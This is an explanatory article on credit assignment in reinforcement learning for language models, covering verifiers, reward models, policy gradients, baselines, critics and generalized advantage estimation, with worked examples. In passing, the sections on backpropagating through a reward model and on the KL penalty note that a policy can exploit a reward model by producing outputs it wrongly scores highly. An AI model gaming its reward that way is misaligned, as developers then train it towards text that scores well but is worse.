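# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning from learned reward models and verifiers

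## The training chain and its terms

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that highly scored behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model has learned to continue text. The model produces an answer, a judge (a second model or an ordinary program) scores it, and a training program changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes.

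The score applies to the whole answer, but the model produces the answer one *token* (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The weight update requires a number for each token that determines whether the token should become more or less likely, and by how much. Deriving those numbers from the score is the *credit assignment problem*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes it more generally as the challenge of associating actions with their long-term consequences.

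Minsky (1961) named the credit assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, long before language models. He asked how a program that has won a game of chess or checkers should divide the credit among the many internal decisions behind the win. The simplest rule is to divide it equally. He thought this rule works when the decisions are sufficiently independent, but that machines whose decisions are that independent can solve only easy problems. As a warning, he cited a program by Friedberg that tried to write very short computer programs by reinforcing individual instructions that had appeared in successful attempts. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought this was partly because a program's success depends on groups of instructions, so credit for a single instruction carries little information.

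Sutton's 1984 University of Massachusetts thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the temporal form of the problem, in which decisions follow one another in time. Agogino, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, defines the structural form as working out what each member of a group of agents contributed to a common task. When a single language model writes a single answer, the problem is temporal, because one decision-maker makes many successive choices and the result comes at the end.

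### From prompt to new weights

One round of training starts with a batch of prompts, such as maths questions or typical user requests. The training program feeds them to the language model, called the *policy* in this setting, which gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. The program draws a token at random from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. One complete answer is a *rollout*. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can lead to quite different rollouts, and many training methods draw several for each prompt.

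The judge then receives each finished rollout with its prompt and returns a number, the *reward*. A reward given only once, for the finished answer, is an *outcome reward*.

At this step in the chain, either a reward model or a verifier scores the answer. A *reward model* is a neural network that has learned from human or AI judgements to give an answer a graded score, such as 2.1 or 1.5. A *verifier* is a program that checks the answer and returns pass or fail, usually as 1 or 0. It may compare the final number with a stored solution, run the answer through a proof checker, or execute tests on code. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses tests to train a model that repairs software. The reward is 1 if the changed code passes every test and 0 otherwise.

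Reward models became standard for language models before verifiers did. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes training against a reward model of human preferences as defining the years 2022 and 2023. Developers of reasoning models then found that they could drop the reward model on problems with checkable answers, and that pass-or-fail rewards alone were enough to bring out long chains of reasoning. Replacing a reward model with a verifier changes little in the rest of the training chain, because both supply the one number per answer that it needs. A verifier such as a test suite does not have to be a smooth function, because the training program uses only the verifier's output and never differentiates the verifier itself.

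The next link in the chain is credit assignment, in which the training program converts the reward for the answer into an *advantage* for each token, a measure of how much better than expected that token turned out. The crudest method is *uniform credit*, which gives every token of an answer the same advantage.

The program then computes a *gradient*. For each token in the rollout, it finds the direction in which to change the weights to make that token more probable at that point, and multiplies this direction by the token's advantage. A negative advantage reverses the direction, and a token with zero advantage contributes nothing. The program adds up the results over all tokens and rollouts and moves the weights a small step in the combined direction. The next round draws its rollouts from the updated policy.

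The reward therefore affects the weights through the advantages. Two training runs with the same prompts, policy and judge can still learn different things if they convert rewards into advantages differently.

### Value, baseline and advantage

"Better than expected" needs an exact meaning, and for that it helps to fix what the expectation depends on. Call the prompt $x$ and the tokens of the answer $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_L$. The *prefix* before token $t$ is the prompt plus everything generated so far:

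$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

In Zhang's notation, this prefix is the state from which the policy chooses its next token. The prefix is the whole state when the model writes a single answer. If the model edits files or browses the web, the result also depends on things outside the text, such as what is on the disk or what a web server will return, and the policy sees these only in part.

The *value* of a prefix is the reward to expect if the policy continues from there, averaged over all the continuations it might produce:

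$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s].$$

With a verifier that returns 1 or 0, the value is simply the chance of ending with a right answer. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the same expectation once the policy has also chosen $a$ as its next token. The advantage of that choice is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

When the reward comes only at the end and a token's sole effect is to extend the text, $Q(s_t, y_t)$ is the value of the next prefix, $V(s_{t+1})$. The advantage of a token is then the change in value it causes, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Similarly, the advantage of a *step*, a meaningful stretch of an answer such as one line of a derivation, is the value after it minus the value before it.

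This way of measuring credit also has a long history. Earlier procedures for learning to predict compared each prediction with the final outcome. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, proposed comparing each prediction with the next one, so that a change in prediction provides credit before the outcome arrives.

In practice the true values are unknown, so the training program must use estimates. The one that needs the least computation takes the reward $R$ of the finished answer and subtracts a *baseline* $b$, a reference level for the reward an answer to this prompt usually gets. Every token then gets $R - b$, which is uniform credit. The baseline reduces noise. Without it, a verifier's rewards of 1 and 0 would push up the probability of every token in every right answer, and wrong answers would have no effect.

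### Four answers to one question

The following example uses illustrative numbers. The question is 17 × 24, and the policy answers it in three steps. It generates four rollouts, A to D. A and B contain the same arithmetic in different words.

| Answer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 × 20 = 340 | 17 × 4 = 68 | 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | 2.1 |
| B | 17 × 20 = 340 | 17 × 4 = 68 | 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | 1.5 |
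| C | 17 × 20 = 340 | 17 × 4 = 58 | 340 + 58 = 398 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 17 × 20 = 340 | 17 × 4 = 68 | 340 + 68 = 418 | 0 | −0.2 |

The verifier compares the last number in each answer with 408, so it passes A and B and fails C and D. The reward model ranks all four answers. It ranks A above B, although both are right, and C above D, although D goes wrong only in its last line. These extra distinctions may be information or noise, depending on how good the reward model is. Neither the verifier nor the reward model identifies where an answer went wrong.

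For A and C, suppose that the chance of ending right is also available at each point, with the verifier as judge:

| Answer | Before step 1 | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

The two rows agree up to the end of step 1 because the answers have the same content until then. The chance there is 0.6 rather than 1 because the policy may still make a mistake later. After C's false product, it drops to 0.1 rather than 0 because the policy sometimes corrects its mistakes. C's third step adds correctly, but it uses the wrong product and ends the answer, so the policy can no longer correct the mistake.

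What credit should C's first step get? The step is right, and it is the same step that A took.

Uniform credit, with the prompt's value of 0.5 as the baseline, gives each of C's steps 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The update therefore makes the correct product, 17 × 20 = 340, less likely by as much as the false one. Using the change in value at each step instead gives +0.1 for the first step, −0.5 for the second and −0.1 for the third. These add up to −0.5, which is C's reward minus the prompt's value, but most of the negative credit goes to the second step, which contains the error. In A, the changes are +0.1, +0.3 and +0.1, which add up to +0.5.

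Uniform credit is correct on average but noisy. Across many answers that open with this same first step, six in ten end right and four in ten end wrong. The step gets +0.5 in each right answer and −0.5 in each wrong one, so its average credit is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1, exactly the change in value. But in the batch of four above, where every answer begins with the right product, two end right and two end wrong, so the step's net credit is zero.

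More samples would fix this but would take more computing time. The alternative is to estimate the values in the second table, which are not known in real training, but the estimates can have errors that more samples will not correct.

### How long real answers are

Real solutions usually involve far more than three steps. According to Zhang, a written solution to a grade-school maths problem runs to about 500 tokens, and one to a hard competition problem to between 10,000 and 30,000 or more. Zhang cites DeepSeek's own report that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company's reasoning model, averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, an American contest for school students. A pass-or-fail verdict on a solution of that length provides at most one bit of information for assigning credit among about 23,000 token choices.

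Agent tasks add another unit, the *turn*. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, for instance to search a code base, edit files and run tests. Its rollout is a complete attempt at the task, made up of turns. Each turn is one model message or tool call plus the environment's reply. Credit can then be assigned at two levels, to turns and to the tokens within them.

Zhang gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns for such tasks, and training runs on software repair fit that range. Most of the solved attempts that Song and colleagues collected took between 20 and 60 turns. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged 455,362 turns over 9,600 rollouts, or about 47 each. *FC-SWE* (2026) compares two training methods for a small software agent and reports averages of 62 and 60 turns per attempt.

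Token counts are less settled. Zhang writes that agent rollouts routinely reach totals of 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. That looks high for software repair. Among the solved attempts of Song and colleagues, only about 5% went beyond 80,000 tokens or 100 turns, though attempts with more turns failed more often, so including failures would raise the count. A good part of the total is text that the policy only reads, such as file contents and test logs. Credit concerns the tokens that the policy chose, which *FC-SWE* counts at between 16,000 and 18,000 per attempt, fewer than 300 a turn. By that measure, an agent's attempt is about as long as a solution to a hard competition problem. The added difficulty comes less from length than from the environment's replies, which introduce chance and hidden circumstances, and from the many turns that may separate a decision from its effect.

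Answer C has a counterpart here. Cui and colleagues point out that a failed attempt may have found the faulty code or partly repaired it, while a successful one may contain unnecessary searches or edits that temporarily broke something. Uniform credit makes the useful search in the failed attempt less likely and the damaging edit in the successful attempt more likely.

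## How a score becomes a gradient without differentiating the judge

To raise the average reward, the training program follows the gradient of that average with respect to the policy's weights. Changing the weights changes how often the policy produces each answer but not the score that answer receives, so the program does not need to differentiate the judge.

### The log-derivative identity

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ responds to prompt $x$ with answer $y$, and $R(x,y)$ for the judge's score. The average reward for the prompt is

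$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

The score does not contain $\theta$, so it passes through the differentiation as a constant:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This sum runs over every possible answer, which is far too many to list. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which is the chain rule for the logarithm rearranged, turns it back into an average over answers that the policy itself produces:

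$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The program can estimate an average of this kind by sampling a few answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

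Each term is the direction that makes one token more probable after its prefix, and the score multiplies every term.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of update rules REINFORCE and proved that the average update points along the gradient of expected reward. He found learning especially slow when a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, since the rule spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past times. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, extend the derivation to text generation and find the same uniform credit.

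In practice, the program treats the sampled answers and their advantages as constants and differentiates only the policy's probabilities. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) describes this for one common training objective. Because the judge is not differentiated, it could be a neural network, a proof checker or a person typing in marks.

A reward model, unlike a proof checker, is differentiable, but the standard method doesn't use its derivative because the policy samples discrete tokens. A slight change in the policy's weights shifts the token probabilities slightly, but the sampled token either stays the same or switches to a different one, so the gradient can't pass from the score back through the token to the weights.

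### One update in numbers

Take a single position with three possible tokens, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The policy computes these from *logits*, one unrestricted number $\ell_i$ per token, with the *softmax* function $p_i = e^{\ell_i} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$. If the program draws token $a$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial \ell_i} = \mathbf{1}[i = a] - p_i,$$

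that is, one minus the probability for the drawn token and minus the probability for every other.

Suppose the program draws the second token and its advantage is +1. The gradient on the logits is then −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. A step of size 0.1 changes the logits by −0.05, +0.07 and −0.02, and the softmax gives the new probabilities. The last row of the table shows the same step with an advantage of −1.

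| | Token 1 | Token 2 (drawn) | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| After, advantage +1 | 0.479 | 0.324 | 0.197 |
| After, advantage −1 | 0.521 | 0.277 | 0.202 |

A positive advantage raises the probability of the drawn token, while a negative advantage lowers it but doesn't identify a better token. Nearly all of the lost probability goes to token 1, only because token 1 was already the most probable. The update contains no information about whether token 1 is better than token 3.

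In a real model, backpropagation carries this gradient from the logits back to the weights. All positions share the same weights, so an update for one token also changes the probabilities at other positions.

### Why a baseline does not bias the gradient

The previous section subtracted a baseline $b$ from the reward. This is legitimate as long as $b$ does not depend on the token drawn. For a given prefix $s$, the baseline's average contribution to the gradient is

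$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so their changes sum to zero. In the three-token example, the gradient is (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) if the program draws the first token, (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) for the second and (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) for the third. Weighted by the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, these average to zero in every coordinate. The baseline can therefore vary with the prompt and the prefix. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), covered in a later section, uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline.

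The baseline does change the variance of the gradient estimate. Suppose the second token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the expected reward is 0.3. The average gradient is (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) with any baseline. The variance of an estimate from a single draw, summed over the three logits, is 0.164 without a baseline and 0.079 with a baseline of 0.3. If we add 10 to every reward, the average gradient stays the same, but the variance without a baseline rises to about 67. This is because every draw is now scaled by a reward of 10 or 11, and the useful signal is the small difference between the two. Reward models can produce such offsets because the zero on their scale may be arbitrary.

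Omitting the baseline can also change the outcome of training. Williams considered a unit with two possible outputs and rewards that are always positive. Without a baseline, whichever output the unit produces becomes more likely, so the unit follows a biased random walk that may settle on the worse output. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update makes the better output more likely.

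Sources differ slightly on which baseline is best. Mishra and colleagues say the expected reward minimises variance, while *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) says it does so "under suitable conditions". The exact optimum can differ from the expected reward because it gives more weight to draws with large gradients. In the example, it is about 0.38 rather than 0.3, but using it lowers the variance only from 0.079 to 0.075. This fits Williams's report that Dayan's simulations of the exact optimum suggested a slight improvement in speed. The exact optimum is also harder to estimate than the expected reward.

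### Why only later rewards count

Some tasks give rewards along the way. Suppose an agent earns 0.2 in its first turn for code that compiles and 1 in its third turn for passing the tests. The tokens of the second turn should get credit for the 1 but not for the 0.2. By the time the second turn begins, the 0.2 is part of the past and no choice of token can change it. It acts just like a baseline: its average contribution to those tokens' gradient is zero, and including it only adds noise. With $r_k$ for the reward that follows token $k$, the gradient becomes

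$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \Big(\sum_{k \ge t} r_k\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Williams sketched the idea of crediting each action only with the rewards that come after it. He suggested treating an episode with several rewards as several overlapping episodes that all start at the beginning. With an outcome reward, this rule excludes nothing, because every token comes before the only reward.

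Mishra and colleagues argue that GRPO is flawed for tasks with a reward at each turn because it credits every turn with the total reward. They show that the resulting error in the advantage grows with the number of turns. But this error consists of past rewards and the difference between the value of the current prefix and the value of the prompt. Both are fixed before the next token is chosen, so by the argument above they cancel in the expected gradient. The error still adds noise, which can be severe over dozens of turns.

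### Training on the answers that passed

With a verifier's rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, failed answers drop out of the estimate. From $N$ sampled answers, what remains is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\,:\,\text{passed}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

This is also the update used in *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce given answers by raising their log-probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the two gradients. They differ in the reward factor and in the source of the answers, which is an expert for supervised fine-tuning and the policy for REINFORCE. For the question 17 × 24, one REINFORCE step without a baseline has the same direction as one supervised step on answers A and B but is half as large, because the sum is divided by four answers instead of two.

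Two common methods follow from this. In *rejection sampling*, a developer generates many answers, discards those the verifier rejects and fine-tunes the model on the rest. *Expert iteration* repeats this process, using the improved model to generate the next batch. With a reward model in place of the verifier, the developer keeps the highest-scoring answers. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) lists this reward-ranked fine-tuning as a way to train against a reward model, alongside REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the next section covers.

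The match with the policy gradient is exact only for the first step after sampling. Developers often take many steps on one collected set, and after the first the answers come from an outdated policy. How many answers they keep for each prompt also matters. If they keep every answer that passed, a prompt that the policy solves nine times in ten supplies nine times as many examples as one that it solves once in ten. If they keep one per prompt, the expected gradient is

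$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, \text{passed}\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta V(x)}{V(x)} = \nabla_\theta \log V(x),$$

where $V(x)$ is the chance of passing. Training then raises the logarithm of the pass rate, which gives difficult prompts more weight, provided that the developer finds a passing answer for them at all.

Williams pointed out that, for a choice between two actions, REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline is the same as a known scheme called linear reward-inaction, which reinforces an action after a success and changes nothing after a failure. The scheme always ends up choosing the same action every time. On average it moves towards the better action, but it has some chance of settling on the worse one. By analogy, a model that trains only on its own successes could settle on a method that works fairly often and stop sampling one that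 works better.

With a baseline, answers C and D affect the update too. This doesn't change the average update over fresh samples, as the baseline proof shows, but it matters a good deal in a finite batch. Fine-tuning on A and B makes C's false product less likely only indirectly, by raising the probability of 68 at a similar point. If an error occurs after a prefix that no passing answer shares, fine-tuning on the passing answers may barely change the error's probability, whereas a negative advantage lowers it directly. But as in the three-token example, the negative advantage doesn't show what to write instead.

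If every answer to a prompt fails, rejection sampling has nothing to train on, a difficulty that the section on pass-or-fail verifiers covers.

### Backpropagating through a reward model

A reward model contains more information than the single score REINFORCE uses. It converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and its score is a differentiable function of those numbers. *Backpropagation*, the standard procedure for computing derivatives through a network, could therefore provide a separate gradient for every position in the answer if the random sampling of each token didn't block it.

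Williams had already examined this obstacle. If a unit draws its output from a normal distribution, one can write the output as $\mu + \sigma z$, where $z$ is a standard normal random number, and differentiate it with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. He showed that this approach fails in general for a unit that outputs only 0 or 1. He also mentioned an algorithm by Munro that follows the same basic plan of learning a model of the reward and backpropagating through it.

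The usual way around the draw is the *Gumbel-softmax* relaxation. Adding a random number $g_i$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each logit and picking the largest sum gives an exact sample from the softmax. The relaxation replaces the picking with another softmax:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{\exp((\ell_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\ell_j + g_j)/\tau)}.$$

The result is a *soft token*, a blend of all tokens. For the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with noise of 0, 1 and 0, a temperature $\tau$ of 1 gives the blend 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. A temperature of 0.1 gives 0.01, 0.99 and 0.00, which is almost a real token. The reward model receives the token embeddings mixed in these proportions, so backpropagation can run from the score to the policy's weights.

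A reward model trained on ordinary text may score such blends unreliably. The *straight-through* method therefore gives it the real token when computing the score and uses the derivative of the soft token on the way back. The score is then for real text, but the gradient is biased because it belongs to a slightly different function. *VGAS* (2026), which concerns models that generate discrete data by gradual denoising, notes that averaging over more noise samples reduces the variance but not this bias. Lowering the temperature brings soft tokens closer to real ones, but *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) describes how the output then becomes nearly constant except at sharp boundaries, so the gradient carries little information.

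*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) tested the approach on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and the reward model was a sentiment classifier built on the same network. After 250 training steps, the straight-through version reached an average test reward of 0.763, against 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO. The version that used soft tokens throughout reached 0.590 and had exploding gradients. Nel attributes the straight-through version's higher reward to its less noisy gradient, which had a standard deviation of 0.003, compared with 0.050 for REINFORCE.

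The result shows that the method can work, but it is weak evidence that the method is better. The raw standard deviation depends on the size of the gradients as well as their noise. The straight-through policy also moved much further from the original model, reaching a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE stayed near zero. A policy that moves further can earn more reward while writing worse text, and the test reward would not reflect this because it measures only sentiment. A gradient through the reward model pushes the policy toward whatever raises the score, including outputs that the reward model scores too highly by mistake.

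Length is another limitation. Nel's continuations had at most 64 tokens, far fewer than a competition maths solution. Backpropagation has to store or recompute the whole chain of soft tokens, each of which is a blend over a vocabulary of about 32,000. To save memory, Nel blended only the 256 most likely tokens. The policy and the reward model must also share a vocabulary. Soft tokens can also destabilise a policy that takes them as input. In *SofT-GRPO* (2025), where a model reasons in soft tokens, raising the Gumbel temperature from 0.1 to 0.25 made training collapse, probably because the blends left the region of embeddings covered in pretraining. That method still relies on a policy gradient, as does *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), which adds Gaussian noise to continuous reasoning tokens and then applies REINFORCE to them.

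A more cautious use of the reward model's gradient has produced stronger evidence. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, keep GRPO's policy gradient and let the reward model's gradient decide only how much each token counts. One backward pass through the reward model, with a straight-through connection, gives a vector $g_t$ at each position, the direction in which the logits would have to move to raise the score. The sampled token has its own direction $k_t$, which in the worked example was (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2). The inner product $d_t = g_t \cdot k_t$ estimates whether making this token more likely would raise the score. The answer's advantage $A$ then becomes

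$$\tilde{A}_t = A \cdot T\, \mathrm{softmax}_t(A\, d_t / \tau)$$

for each of its $T$ tokens, with $\tau$ here controlling how unequal the weights are. They average 1, so the answer as a whole keeps its advantage.

Hu and colleagues compared this with plain GRPO on general instructions, using benchmarks separate from the training reward. For the base version of Qwen3-14B, the win rate rose from 37.4% to 49.6% on AlpacaEval and from 28.5% to 39.3% on Arena-Hard. Shuffling the same weights among the tokens of each answer lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 32.6%, below plain GRPO, so the gain depended on which tokens got the weight. But on the instruction-tuned version, both win rates rose by only about one point, less than the standard deviation across three runs. The method added 5.7% to 9.1% to computing time across the four models tested. Because the weights depend on the sampled tokens,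 the baseline proof does not apply to them, and the update is a biased estimate of the policy gradient. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) similarly derives token rewards from the gradient of a reward model that scores steps.

None of these methods works with a proof checker. The checker can't parse a blend of 54% of one command and 33% of another. The straight-through method would give it real text, but the backward pass requires a derivative of the verdict, and a verdict of 0 or 1 has no useful derivative because it either stays the same or jumps. A developer could train a network to predict the verdict and backpropagate through that, but the network would be a reward model, with a reward model's errors. For black-box judges, *VGAS* uses the policy gradient, despite its higher variance.

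## From a reward model's score to per-token credit with a critic

The standard method adds another network, the *critic*, instead of using the reward model's gradient. At each point in an answer, the critic predicts how much reward is still to come, and the training program assigns credit from the changes in that prediction. Zhang traces the method to InstructGPT, a 2022 model that OpenAI trained using a reward model of human preferences and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that usually includes a critic.

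### From a pair of answers to a score

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. A judge reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, describe the usual way of turning such choices into scores, the *Bradley-Terry model*. It assumes that the probability of a judge preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

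$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R_\phi(x, y_w) - R_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model's weights $\phi$ so that the choices the judges actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(x, y_w) - R_\phi(x, y_l)\big).$$

In the running example, the reward model scores answer A at 2.1 and answer B at 1.5. The difference of 0.6 corresponds to a 65% chance that a judge prefers A. If the judge does prefer A, the loss is 0.44, and its gradient widens the gap with a strength of 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. If the judge prefers B, the loss is 1.04, and its gradient narrows the gap with a strength of 0.65. The scores of A and D differ by 2.3, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is already 91%, and training on a judgment in favor of A changes the weights very little.

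The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding the same number to all of them leaves it unchanged. The zero on the scale is therefore arbitrary and may vary from prompt to prompt. An answer that scores 2.1 on one question isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 1.5 on another, so the training program needs a baseline that depends on the prompt.

To build a reward model, developers usually add a linear layer to a fine-tuned language model. This layer converts the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. It could do the same at any other token, but the loss uses only the number at the last token. This causes problems when developers reuse the reward model as a critic.

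### A reward for every token

The program assigns the score to the last token, normally the marker that ends the answer, and zero to all the others. It then subtracts a *KL penalty* from the reward of every token, a cost for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$r_t = \mathbf{1}[t = L]\, R_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

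The logarithm measures how much more probable the policy makes the token than the reference does, and $\beta$ sets the price. The log-ratio of a step is the sum over its tokens. Suppose that A's three steps have log-ratios of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6, and that $\beta$ is 0.05:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Penalty term | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
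| Reward | −0.02 | +0.01 | 2.07 |
| Sum of this and later rewards | 2.06 | 2.08 | 2.07 |

A log-ratio of 0.4 means the policy makes the first step about 1.5 times as probable as the reference does. The policy makes the second step less probable than the reference does, so that step receives a small bonus. Over many samples, though, the average log-ratio at a given prefix is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the penalty lowers the average reward whenever the policy differs from the reference.

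The penalty is the only part of the reward that differs from token to token, but it carries no information about the quality of the answer. A correct but unusual phrase gets the same penalty as a false one with the same log-ratio. The penalty also makes little difference to how credit is divided among the tokens. Each token is credited with the sum of the rewards from its own position onwards, and the bottom row of the table shows that these sums are almost equal.

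Treating the penalty as a constant doesn't change the expected gradient as long as the answers come from the current policy, even though the penalty, unlike the score, depends on the policy's weights. The omitted term, $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, is then zero for the same reason that a baseline's contribution is.

The penalty is mainly meant to keep the policy near the kind of text it started from, where the reward model's scores are more trustworthy. This reason is weaker with a verifier, because a policy cannot exploit a fixed rule in the way it can exploit a reward model. For this reason, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) set $\beta$ to zero when training with an answer matcher in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*.

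### What the critic learns

The critic is structured much like a reward model, but at every position it outputs a number, $V_\phi(s_t)$, that estimates the value of the prefix. Developers often initialise the critic from the reward model because both map a piece of text to a single number.

Once a batch of rollouts has its rewards, the program computes a target $G_t$ for each prefix. In the simplest version, this is the sum of the rewards that actually followed. The program then changes the critic's weights to reduce the squared error

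$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2.$$

A prefix's value is the average outcome over many rollouts, but a single rollout gives only one outcome. Training the critic with squared error moves its prediction toward the average, because the prediction that minimises squared error is the mean of the targets. For example, after 17 × 20 = 340, six targets in ten are 1 and four are 0, so the best prediction is 0.6.

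A prefix thousands of tokens long will almost never occur twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar prefixes. Generalising lets it apply what it learned on one problem to another, but is also the source of its errors. The critic takes up memory too, since it is often about as large as the policy. It also has to be updated as the policy changes, so *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gave the critic twice the policy's learning rate.

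### Generalized advantage estimation

With a critic, the program can estimate a token's advantage in at least two ways. It can subtract the critic's prediction just before the token from the rewards that followed. Or it can compare the critic's predictions just before and just after the token, ignoring what happened later. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) combined the two estimates using a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 to teach simulated robots to walk.

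The building block is the *temporal-difference error*, the amount by which the critic's prediction turns out wrong after one more token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards and is usually 1 for language models. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so $V(s_{t+1})$ is zero there. *Generalized advantage estimation* adds up the errors from the current token onwards, giving each less weight the further away it is:

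$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

If the final reward is the verifier's 1 or 0, there is no KL penalty, and the critic predicts exactly the chances given earlier for A and C, the errors are the changes in value from the first section: +0.1, +0.3 and +0.1 for A's steps and +0.1, −0.5 and −0.1 for C's. The program computes the advantages backwards from the last step. Each step's advantage is its error plus $\lambda$ times the next step's advantage. With $\lambda$ = 0.95, C's last step gets −0.1, its second step −0.5 + 0.95 × (−0.1) = −0.595, and its first step 0.1 + 0.95 × (−0.595) = −0.465.

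| $\lambda$ | A, step 1 | A, step 2 | A, step 3 | C, step 1 | C, step 2 | C, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | +0.275 | +0.35 | +0.1 | −0.175 | −0.55 | −0.1 |
| 0.95 | +0.475 | +0.395 | +0.1 | −0.465 | −0.595 | −0.1 |
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

So $\lambda$ controls how much C's good first step is penalized for the mistake that follows it. At $\lambda = 0$, the step gets +0.1, the same as the identical step in A. Its credit is positive only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.19, and at 0.95 it is almost as negative as under uniform credit. At 1, every step's credit is the final reward minus the critic's prediction before that step, so the critic serves only as a baseline.

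When the critic is accurate, this blame is noise that averages out, as it does under uniform credit, but a low $\lambda$ needs fewer samples. Schulman and colleagues showed that a $\lambda$ below 1 biases the gradient only if the critic is inaccurate, whereas a $\gamma$ below 1 can bias it even with a perfect critic. With both set to 1, the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the critic is. They considered bias the more serious problem because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

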